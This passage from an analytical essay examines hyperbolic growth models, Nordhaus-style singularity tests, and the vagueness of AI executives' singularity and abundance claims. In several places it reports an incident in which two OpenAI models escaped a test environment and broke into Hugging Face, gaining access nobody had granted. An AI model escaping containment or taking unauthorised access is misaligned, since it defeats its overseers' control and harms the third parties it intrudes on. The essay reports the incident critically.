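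This undermines one of the 1960 paper's most persuasive claims, that Elizabeth I could have used its equation to predict doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If Yakovenko is right about the earlier data, a statistician in 1700 would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because the population figures gave no sign of the coming industrial revolution.

After 2000 the data bend away from the straight line. Yakovenko replaced the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. That forecast already looks doubtful. Popular Science put the population at about 8.3 billion in October 2026, although the World Bank figures Yakovenko used run slightly lower. The United Nations projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits the last three centuries well, but von Foerster's curve also fit the data available in 1960.

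### From population to world output

The economist Michael Kremer developed a more durable version of von Foerster's idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argued that more people have more ideas, and that everybody can use a good idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology then allowed more people to survive, and they had more ideas in turn. Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Population in his model did not have to reach infinity, because the model allowed births to fall once people became rich enough.

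The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same acceleration in world output as a series of three modes, hunting, farming and industry. Each grew at a roughly constant rate, about a hundred times that of the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a new mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. That would be a far greater change than most people mean by transformation, but output would still not become infinite. A hyperbola and a few exponentials can fit the same patchy history, so the history alone cannot establish that growth is heading for a singularity.

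Roodman (2020) returned to hyperbolic growth in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* but added chance. His model, set out in the technical paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treats departures from the curve as part of the process, whereas a smooth formula ignores them as errors. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions can therefore shift the path permanently, and the model gives a range of possible futures instead of one date. Fitted to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE, it made an eventual explosion almost certain, with a median date of 2047. It also gave a 50% chance that growth would reach 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by his colleague Tom Davidson. The two dates are only four years apart because hyperbolic growth accelerates most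 just before it reaches infinity.

Roodman did not treat 2047 as a forecast to plan around. He thought the range of possible futures was wide and included collapse, either from severe environmental damage or from the creative process behind growth going wrong, as it might with dangerous AI. Most of the historical output figures fell near the middle of what his model would have predicted at the time, which is a better test than fitting a curve to them afterwards. But estimates of world output in 5000 BCE are rough guesses, and the far more reliable recent figures do not show acceleration.

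Growth in world output accelerated over ten thousand years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains how both patterns could hold. For most of history, more output meant more people and therefore more ideas, which raised output further. In the late nineteenth century richer families began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. Technology kept improving, but without that feedback growth stopped accelerating. On this account, we can infer little about a singularity from the past unless something restores the link between output and population.

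### When automated research produces a singularity

AI could restore it if machines can do research, because a richer economy can build more machines even when it does not have more children. A standard equation for research shows what else is needed. Write *A* for the level of technology and *R* for the amount of research effort, and suppose that

d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*R*·*A*^φ.

Here *c* is a constant, and φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. The lower φ is, the faster ideas become harder to find. In the earlier examples, φ is about 0.4 when each doubling of research ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and about −0.3 when each takes 2.5 times as much.

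While people do the research, *R* can only grow as fast as the number of researchers, and for any φ below 1 technology grows at a steady percentage at best. Now suppose that machines do all the research and that a fixed share of output pays for them. In the simplest case, output is proportional to technology, so *R* is too. The equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*^(1+φ),

which is the hyperbolic equation with φ in place of *e*. Technology becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above zero. Otherwise it does not.

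Investment makes the condition easier to meet. A country with better technology can also afford more factories and computers, so its output rises more than in proportion to its technology. If capital receives a third of income, a common assumption, output rises as *A*^1.5, and a singularity occurs whenever φ is above −0.5. This means a singularity can occur even if each doubling of technology takes up to 2.8 times as much research as the last.

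In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which output becomes infinite at a finite date. They distinguished this from an economy whose growth rate rises forever but whose output is finite at every date. The second outcome can occur if machines take over all production of goods while technology improves at a steady pace. For example, if annual growth is 3% now and doubles every 20 years, it reaches 96% after a century. Both outcomes require that no essential task stays at human speed.

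The evidence on φ differs between computer chips and the wider economy. Chips, at about 14% more effort per doubling, are well inside the limit. For the American economy as a whole, the economists who produced the chip figures estimated that each doubling of productivity takes roughly eight times as much research as the last. On that estimate, automating research would speed up growth without making it hyperbolic. A singularity would then require fast-improving fields, such as chips and software, to speed up progress in the slower ones.

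Some economists who take AI seriously leave this feedback out of their models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. Nearly all of the extra growth comes from AI doing existing work. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because physical tasks hold research back and because a one-off increase in research effort raises the eventual level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

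Korinek and colleagues say their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and that its figure for innovation is probably too low. Because of the missing feedback, the model cannot produce the singularities of Aghion, Jones and Jones, or the explosive acceleration that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek found in a separate 2026 paper. The models differ because they were built to answer different questions, and Charles Jones worked on both this one and the one with Aghion. The economy can still grow at 15% a year in the extreme scenario, even though the model has no singularity.

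### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), asked what signs would appear in economic statistics if a singularity were approaching, by which he meant growth that keeps accelerating because of computing and AI, whether or not it ever becomes infinite. His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other goods and inputs. When farming became more productive, food became cheap and people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further progress in farming mattered less to overall growth. If computing follows the same pattern, industries that improve more slowly will come to dominate the economy. If firms instead replace so much labour with cheap computing that they spend a growing share of their budgets on it, the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes larger and growth accelerates.

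In that second case, productivity growth should speed up, capital should receive a growing share of income, and information equipment should become a larger part of all capital. The capital stock should also grow faster and faster relative to output. Wages should eventually accelerate too, because even a shrinking share of such a fast-growing economy would be large. Nordhaus found that capital's share of income and information equipment's share of capital were both rising, but most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

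The American figures quoted earlier allow a rough update of three of the tests.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's result | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Total factor productivity rose by 3.9% in 2021, 1.6% in 2023 and 0.8% in 2025 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Labour's share fell to a record low of 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Wage growth accelerates | No | Real hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026 |

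The result has not changed much. Output per hour rose quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but one quarter is not enough to show acceleration. The economy passes only one test, which is the least informative because the labour share has long been declining.

These tests would probably not give much warning. In the example with *e* equal to 1, growth takes almost 17 years to rise from 3% to 6%, and a rise that gradual is hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. Negative results are good evidence that a singularity is not already under way in the economy as a whole. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over research, because that would change the equation, much as the Industrial Revolution did for Yakovenko's statistician in 1700.

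### What an infinite value means

Nothing that people can count becomes infinite, so an equation that gives an infinite value at some date must stop being accurate before then. Physicists are used to this. Yakovenko mentions materials whose response to an electric field should, according to a simple formula, become infinite at a certain temperature. At that temperature, the material changes to a different state. The formula is useful for predicting roughly where a change will occur, but it does not describe what comes afterwards.

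A growth equation is even less useful than that, because it does not show how close to the predicted date it will stay accurate. Suppose again that growth starts at 3% and *e* is 1. If the equation fails after 20 years, the economy will have grown to two and a half times its original size, and if it fails after 33 years, to a hundred times. Output cannot become infinite, but that rules out neither case, and almost everyone would call the second a transformation.

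The doomsday equation failed early, but the population still almost tripled between 1960 and 2026. A forecaster using a hyperbolic model therefore has to name a finite quantity and a date before the model reaches infinity, such as world output reaching ten times its present level by 2050. People can then check the forecast.

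## Why many transformation claims cannot be checked

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have said that the Singularity has begun or is close, but they have rarely named a quantity or a date. Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." A black hole's event horizon is the boundary past which nothing can return, so he seems to have meant that nobody could now reverse the process. Thirteen months later, he said on a podcast that we are in the singularity and that "this is the moment".

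Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, said in early January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". He called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026) and called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). On 31 January, when AI agents were posting on their own social network, he wrote that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

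Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed a Google event in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later, he explained that he interprets the word to mean "the era that we're in" (Albergotti, 2026). In June, he said that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution" and arrive ten times faster (McDowell, 2026).

### Harmless vagueness

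Some vague words, such as "adult", cause no trouble. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but everybody agrees that a forty-year-old is one and a four-year-old is not. People also agree that adulthood depends mostly on age and maturity. When a country needs a sharp line for voting, its legislature picks one, usually 18, and someone who would have preferred 17 still means the same thing by "adult".

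"Singularity" is different because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has happened. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity because the models did not set their own goals or sustain themselves. Altman made his podcast remark within days of the break-in. More facts about the incident would not resolve their disagreement, because they have different ideas of what counts as the Singularity.

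### Five faults

The most basic fault is a missing definition. Altman never defined the singularity in his essay, so news outlets supplied their own definitions after his podcast remark. The definition matters because, as Mint reports, Altman had earlier predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030. If the singularity means that AI has overtaken people, he either moved his forecast up by four years or meant something else.

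Hassabis defined the singularity as "the era that we're in", and by that definition it has arrived whatever AI can do. A February 2026 post called *AGI is Here* makes a bold claim in a better way, by listing what its author, in 2018, would have expected of AGI, including novel reasoning, planning and achieving goals. Those criteria are loose, but readers can dispute them one at a time, and the author could not easily weaken them to suit the latest models.

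Some transformation claims also lack a threshold. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", and that amazing things soon become routine. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new capability can then serve as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It is hard to think of anything that would count as evidence against it. Almost any decade would also fit Altman's prediction that the 2030s may not be "wildly different" in the most important ways, but probably will be in other very important ways.

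If a claim gives no date, nobody can show that it has failed, because the change could still come later. Altman, for example, wrote that when people look back in a few decades, "the gradual changes will have amounted to something big". Hassabis did give a date when he said that in ten years we will realise we were in the foothills, but he was predicting what people will think, and he didn't say what would have happened by then to convince them.

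Musk gives many dates, but a date is much less useful without a definition. Electrek reports that he predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. It counts the 2025 prediction as a failure, which is fair by most standards, but some people were already calling certain systems AGI that year. *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026. "As early as" allows any later year, so the prediction would not be wrong if 2026 ended without such an AI.

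A comparison can be checked only if it specifies a measure. Altman called ChatGPT "more powerful than any human who has ever lived" because hundreds of millions of people rely on it, but the same reasoning would make Google Maps more powerful than any human too.

Hassabis's comparison sounds more exact because it has numbers in it, but it can be read in several ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that the Industrial Revolution raised income per person by 1% a year for a century, to 2.7 times its starting level. Ten times the impact in a tenth of the time could mean that income rises by ten times as much, to about 18 times its starting level within a decade, which would take growth of about 34% a year. It could also mean ten times as many doublings, which would take growth of 170% a year. Hassabis may not have been thinking about income at all, since he talks more about science and medicine.

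The last fault is to treat evidence of a capability as evidence of a social effect. As LaPresse describes Musk's view, AI surpasses human intelligence and this leads to an era of extraordinary abundance. These are separate claims, and evidence that a model is brilliant at mathematics supports only the one about intelligence. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and workers have to decide when to trust the systems.

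### Dismissals can be vague too

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has dismissed the more dramatic forecasts, saying in TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* that no researcher has "any reasonable ability to create god AI". He used the term for a system that fully understands human language, molecules, proteins and physics. No person fully understands physics, so an AI could be better than every living scientist and still fall short of Huang's standard. He has also said that a "God AI" may exist someday, according to Windows Central, so there is no date by which his dismissal could be checked.

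Huang was more precise in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned and warned that AI researchers believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there's '0% chance' that world will end* (2026). This forecast has a date and a probability, but it is still a poor test. Nobody could score it if the world ended. If the world survives, Huang gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and somebody who thought the chance was 5% gets 0.0025, which is too small a difference to favour Huang much.

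### Altman's dated predictions

Altman deserves credit for specifying years for some of his claims. His essay described what had arrived in 2025 and made predictions for 2026 and 2027.

| Year | What Altman wrote in June 2025 | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do "real cognitive work" have arrived, and writing code will never be the same. | Largely right about code, though perhaps early about agents |
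| 2026 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" will likely arrive. | Probably right, at least in mathematics |
| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive. | Not yet due |

The claim about 2025 has held up well for programming. Albergotti reports that Google showed a product building an operating system on its own for less than $1,000, a job that would once have taken teams of engineers months. Google ran the demonstration itself, so it probably shows the product at its best. Hassabis said in the same interview that agents were "starting to work" and that 2026 felt like the beginning, which suggests Altman was about a year early.

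The best evidence for Altman's 2026 prediction comes from his own company. According to Axios, OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If mathematicians confirm even one of those results, the prediction was right. People still choose the research goals and validate the results, but Altman did not predict that they would stop.

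However, "novel insights" is a low bar, which DeepMind's AlphaGo program had already met in 2016, nine years before Altman made his prediction. Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that AlphaGo found new strategies in a game that people had played for more than 2,000 years.

Altman's robot prediction is even weaker, because "may" allows for either outcome and factories have used robots for decades. The Indian Express reported that he had forecast such robots would be commonplace by 2027, which would be much easier to check, but he did not write that. His essay also predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall to near the cost of electricity, which would be a good forecast if it gave a year instead of "eventually".

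### Marcus's tests

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, answered Altman and Musk by trying several definitions in turn. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. That is slightly unfair to Musk and Hassabis, who had both described it, but neither of them specified what to look for.

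Marcus's best test uses Good's ultraintelligent machine. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so one important task that people still do better shows that no such machine exists. Marcus listed ten tasks from an earlier bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and judged that AI at the time could do at most two. He is not a neutral judge of his own bet. His count may also be out of date because OpenAI released Astra afterwards, but an AI that could do nine of the ten tasks would still not meet Good's definition.

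This does not rule out that an intelligence explosion has started, because an AI that is very bad at some of Marcus's tasks could still be excellent at designing AI, which is the ability Good's argument depends on. Axios reports that people still set the goals of AI research, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. That evidence is more relevant, and it shows that any explosion has not reached the stage at which machines can manage without people.

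Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reach a similar conclusion by a weaker argument. They say today's models cannot make themselves smarter because their internal settings do not change while they run. But a model with fixed settings could still design a better successor, which is what Good imagined machines doing. Their stronger point is that people still start every round of training. They also think it makes no sense to ask whether machines are more intelligent than people, since each is far better at some things. If so, the claim that AI has overtaken us is too confused to be true or false, although people can still compare the two on particular tasks, as Marcus did.

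Marcus also checked whether the Singularity has arrived in the sense Kurzweil describes, with people merging with AI through brain-computer interfaces. This clearly has not happened, so anyone who says this kind of Singularity is here is wrong. It doesn't count against Kurzweil's own forecast, because he expected the merger around 2045.

The test about human control only partly works. Marcus argued that people can still switch AI off, and that the Hugging Face break-in happened during a drill that a person had launched without the usual safeguards. OpenAI shut the models down, which is good evidence that they had not permanently escaped human control. It is much weaker evidence that anyone controls the pace of the technology as a whole. Marcus blamed greed for the failure to stop, and shutting down one company's model leaves its competitors' models running. Vinge had expected this kind of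 competition to make the Singularity impossible to prevent.

Marcus said little to support his view that people can still predict the future. He could have cited forecasters whose predictions about AI and society had remained accurate. His own prediction that superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade could become part of a record of accurate forecasts.

Marcus's weakest test is about jobs. He described companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Some executives blamed the limitations of AI, but the Wall Street Journal article he quoted also said that economic uncertainty had held back hiring, so the reversal may partly reflect a better economy. More importantly, an intelligence explosion could begin in a few laboratories while employers elsewhere were still hiring. His observation that the promised age of abundance has not arrived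 has a similar weakness, because abundance is a supposed result of the Singularity and could come years later.

The economist Basil Halperin has a test that uses published interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up rates. His rule of thumb, reported in Fortune (2026), is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. Growth of 10% a year would therefore mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of heavy spending on AI infrastructure, but they remain far below that level. The test only measures what investors expect, and they could be wrong. Fear of a catastrophe could also raise rates, because people who don't expect to survive have little reason to save.

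### A threshold with no immediate effect

Better definitions might not make these announcements more useful. *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, argues that no level of AI capability will have sudden effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and quickly helped to end a war. Even if an AI system passed every agreed test of general intelligence, businesses would still have to build products around it and train people to use them.

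Narayanan and Kapoor found a problem with each common way of defining AGI. OpenAI's 2018 definition refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns effects that people care about, but whether a system meets it depends on society as well as the machine. For example, if we do not let AI run large experiments on patients, it cannot do a medical researcher's whole job, however capable it is. Other definitions require human-like understanding, which is hard to observe. The most common ones use test scores, which are easy to check, but developers can train a system to do well on a test without making it much more useful.

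Test scores can also depend on the set-up. A few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Huang declared that it was AGI. The Next Web (2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, had given the model two scores on launch day. The model scored 99.9% when run in software with features that OpenAI had designed and 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard software. If the threshold for AGI had been 90%, the model would have passed in the first set-up and failed in the second.

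Some of the executives partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. Huang himself called the AGI milestone senseless on an earnings call, according to TechSpot. Windows Central reports that Altman expects AGI to "whoosh by" with surprisingly little effect on society. If Altman is right, people cannot infer much about their jobs or incomes from an announcement that AGI has arrived.

AI as Normal Technology is less convincing about danger. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. They think people can keep AI under control by limiting its power, whatever its capabilities. But at Hugging Face the models used their capabilities to get access that nobody had given them. The attack also didn't depend on businesses adopting the technology first. The incident suggests that some effects of a new capability could be sudden,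 though it doesn't show that control is impossible, because OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they could be wrong about self-improvement. They think some effects might be abrupt if AI can speed up AI research without limit, and they want early-warning systems for this. Such a system would have to track how much of the research AI is doing and how fast the research is progressing, because a machine could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself.

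### In defence of imprecise claims

A gradual change may have no sharp boundary, and this is Altman's best defence. Historians cannot name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but it still happened. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact threshold, but a gradual change still has to be measured over time, and Altman has not said what he would measure. The defence also makes his podcast remark less interesting, because without a tipping point, July 2026 was no more "the moment" than July 2025.

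A defender of vague claims could also argue, following Vinge, that if minds greater than ours are about to take charge of progress, nobody can describe the results in detail. That argument excuses vagueness only about what happens after such minds exist. People can investigate whether they exist yet by comparing machines with human experts. And anyone who says the results are unforeseeable cannot also be confident that they will be "hugely positive".

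The most practical defence is that an imprecise warning can still justify preparation. Suppose an engineer tells a village that the dam above it could fail, but cannot say when. If a flood wall costs £1 million and would prevent £100 million of damage, it is worth building as long as the chance of failure during the wall's lifetime is above 1%. The villagers can therefore decide to build it without knowing whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

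People can prepare for a dam failure because they know what one is and which precautions would help. The right precautions against the Singularity depend on which meaning of the term is correct. If software is about to improve itself rapidly, governments need to monitor AI laboratories, but if machines are about to take most jobs, they need a plan for unemployment. So people who agree that something enormous is coming can still disagree about what to do. Sam Altman ended his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by hoping that the world would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, replied that the default is for everything to be "not fine".

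Anyone who uses this defence therefore has to name a danger specific enough to prepare for and estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is. The defence also applies only to warnings about what might happen. It doesn't support Altman and Musk's claims that the Singularity had already begun, because the usefulness of preparing for something is not evidence that it has started.

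## Whether the promised abundance is vague or trivial

Many people who announce the Singularity also promise abundance, meaning that AI will make goods and services plentiful and cheap for everyone. Critics object that this is vague, because people make the promise without specifying a good, quantity, recipient or date, so nobody could tell whether it had come true. They also object that it is trivial, because the examples given, such as bigger houses and robot servants, are more of what rich societies already have. Each objection applies to some versions of the promise but not others.

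### From castles to cures

Musk's promise of abundance has grown over time. *Elon Musk says AI will create a future* (Taylor, 2023) reported his prediction that nobody would need a job and everybody would receive a "universal high income". Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) made "sustainable abundance" the company's mission. It promises to eliminate scarcity and declares that "Growth is infinite", but it gives no production targets or dates. *Tesla Unveils ‘Master Plan Part IV’ With Focus on Sustainable Abundance* (Crouse, 2025) noted that the new plan had fewer specific goals than the one before it.

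In January 2026 Musk said saving for retirement would be irrelevant in 10 or 20 years because people would have an income that buys "whatever you want" (ABP Live's *Universal High Income, Free Goods*). In April he proposed that the US government pay this income by cheque. He also said output would rise by several orders of magnitude and everyone could have a penthouse (NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*). In September he told Chinese television that robots could build anyone a castle (Fakti.bg's *Elon Musk predicted an era of abundance with AI and robots*).

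"Several orders of magnitude" is at least a quantity. If "several" means three, output would have to grow a thousandfold, which would take 20 years at 41% annual growth, or 10 years if output doubled every year. But Musk gave no date for this increase, and even an economy growing at 2% a year would eventually reach that size.

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur on whose podcast Musk gave his retirement advice, made a more modest promise in *Abundance* (2012). He and his co-author, the journalist Steven Kotler, argued that technology could provide everyone with clean water, food, housing, education, medical care and energy within a generation. They said they were not promising a life of luxury. Their list is short enough to check item by item, although terms such as "affordable housing" still need a threshold.

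The most detailed promises come from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He defined "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

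Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He therefore thinks a huge supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts they could fit a century of progress into a year, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

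The table ranks the promises from most to least specific.

| Promise | What people get | How much | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei on health | Prevention or cures for named diseases, and longer lives | Cancer deaths fall by 95% or more, and people live to 150 | Everyone eventually, with perhaps half the benefits reaching the poorest countries within the period | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI |
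| Diamandis and Kotler | Water, food, housing, education, medical care and energy | Enough for a decent life | Everyone | Within a generation of 2012 |
| Musk on universal high income | "Whatever you want" | Output rises by several orders of magnitude | Everyone, although the cheques would come from the US government | 10 or 20 years for the end of retirement saving |
| Tesla on sustainable abundance | Labour, transport and energy | Not stated | Everyone | Not stated |

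### Checking Amodei's figures

Because Amodei gives numbers, people can check whether they are consistent. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, 50 years of progress would cut them by 64% and 100 years by 87%. A cut of 95% would take almost 150 years, which is more progress than the compressed century he describes would bring. He might reply that cures do not arrive at a steady percentage each year, and he admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make his list.

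Amodei's forecast for lifespan has a weaker basis. He calls a doubling to 150 "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. Most of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, the same one-off gain that misled von Foerster. Curing the diseases of old age would not repeat it. The demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues estimated in 1990 that eliminating all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because people who avoid cancer eventually die of something else. Amodei accepts that a lifespan of 150 would require drugs that slow ageing itself, but still relies on the trend.

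He also described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. If income per person grew by 20% a year from his figure of $2,000, it would reach about $12,400 in ten years, which is close to China's level. But the region's population grows by about 2.5% a year, so 20% growth in the whole economy would raise income per person to only about $9,700 in that time, and matching China's present level would take about twelve years.

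None of these promises has a fixed date because their deadlines depend on when powerful AI arrives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay, Amodei said that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027, the promises about health would be due between 2032 and 2037. If it arrived in 2050, nobody could say they had failed until 2060.

### Who is right about vagueness

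The essayist Freddie deBoer objected that the singularity as a whole is vague. In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, he argued that nobody has set criteria for recognising runaway AI, so nobody can show that a prediction about it was wrong. He thought this suited journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price, because vagueness lets them make grander claims. He regarded the AI utopia as essentially the same prediction as AI doom, because both depend on a machine that rapidly improves itself. He has since offered a wager with written criteria.

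DeBoer's argument is strong against "sustainable abundance" and an income that buys "whatever you want". It is much weaker against Amodei. DeBoer may be right that the mechanism is undefined, but a health ministry can still check the promised result by counting cancer deaths, without deciding whether a singularity caused the decline.

A vague promise can do harm if people act on it. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's advice not to save for retirement alongside a survey in which fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from savings. Suppose someone follows the advice and stops saving $500 a month. If the money would have earned 4% a year after inflation, they give up about $183,000 in savings over 20 years. If Musk is right, someone who kept saving has lost very little, because money no longer matters. Saving is therefore sensible even if his forecast is quite likely to come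 true.

The science writer Adam Becker has complained about vagueness too. In an interview, Riley's *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, he recalled a Silicon Valley dinner where the guests all discussed when AGI would arrive without having a definition of it. But some of the promises he criticises are specific. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Becker, 2025), a chapter of his book that shares its title with Amodei's essay, recounts Kurzweil's prediction that molecular-scale machines would make almost any physical product cheaply in the 2020s. No such machine exists, and only three years of the decade remain. Kurzweil also said in 2009 that technology would be able to restore his body to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen. He deserves some credit for making testable predictions, but their failure is a good reason to doubt his later dates.

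### Who is right about triviality

Becker's chapter also raises the triviality objection. He describes the world after Kurzweil's Singularity as a virtual reality that nobody can leave, and says the aim is to turn the universe into "a padded playground". He told Riley that Yudkowsky wants everybody to live in a mansion with robot servants. Becker's complaint is partly about taste, but he also thinks these visions reduce politics, economics and social life to problems that a powerful enough computer could solve, when greater wealth would not settle a dispute about who should govern.

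Another of his examples comes from the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who estimated that one kilogram of mature nanotechnology could rebuild every building, road and vehicle in the United States within a week. Rebuilding everything, however quickly, would only give Americans the country they already have. The machines would be valuable only if people used them to make something better, and the estimate does not specify what that would be.

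One test of whether a promise is trivial is whether a billionaire can already buy what it offers. Billionaires can already buy Musk's examples, penthouses and castles, so his promise would only spread existing luxuries more widely. Amodei's promises about health may be too optimistic, but they are not trivial, because no billionaire can buy a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a lifespan of 150. He expected some readers to call his essay "pretty tame" and replied that society probably could not absorb much faster change.

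Whether spreading an existing luxury is trivial also depends on who receives it. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. An extra $2,000 a year would double the average income in sub-Saharan Africa but raise the American average by less than 3%. Clean water and a reliable doctor are ordinary in rich countries, but they would change the life of a family without them more than a castle would change Musk's.

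### What cheap production cannot supply

Some things stay scarce however much robots produce. The economist Fred Hirsch called many of them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). People value a positional good partly because others lack it. First place in a race is a simple example, since giving everyone a gold medal would not make everyone the winner.

Another example is Musk's reply when someone asked him who would get the penthouse if money meant nothing. He said everyone could have one. But a penthouse is on the top floor, and a forty-storey building with one flat per floor has only one. Robots could in principle build a separate tower for each person. But Manhattan has about 59 square kilometres of land and 1.7 million residents, so each tower would stand on a plot about six metres square, with no room for streets or parks and with its view blocked by the neighbouring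 towers.

Musk may only have meant that everyone could have a large, comfortable home with a terrace. Robots could not give everyone the best home in the city, but they could plausibly give everyone a home like this, because one person's comfortable home does not make another's less comfortable.

Land is scarce for a different reason. Suppose two families want the same house beside a lake, and one can pay $500,000 and the other $480,000. The richer family gets it for slightly more than $480,000. If both families become ten times richer, the same family gets the house, but the price rises to about $4.8 million. Musk argues that his cheques would not cause inflation because AI would increase output faster than the government increased the supply of money. Even if he is right about average prices, the price of land could still soar. Land is less strictly limited than first place in a race, since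 taller buildings and faster transport let more people live near the places they like.

People also value some services because a person provides them. A patient may want a friend at the bedside, and a believer may want a priest to hear a confession. An hour of undivided attention takes an hour of somebody's time, so on average people cannot receive more of it than they give. AI could free people from other work to give more of it, but only up to the number of hours in the day. Tesla's plan calls time "our most limited resource".

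Tastes can change, however. Most people now listen to recorded music far more often than to live musicians, and they may come to accept machines in other roles where they now want a person. That change is welcome if the machine does the job well. But *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of automated customer service, which often saves the company money by making customers do more of the work. If the call takes twice as long, the customer is worse off even though the price has not changed.

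### Output and distribution

Even if AI greatly increases output, somebody has to decide who gets it. The labour share in the United States is now about 53%. If output grew tenfold and the labour share fell to 5%, workers who used to receive 53 out of 100 would receive 50 out of 1,000. They would be slightly poorer than before, unless they also owned shares in the companies that gained.

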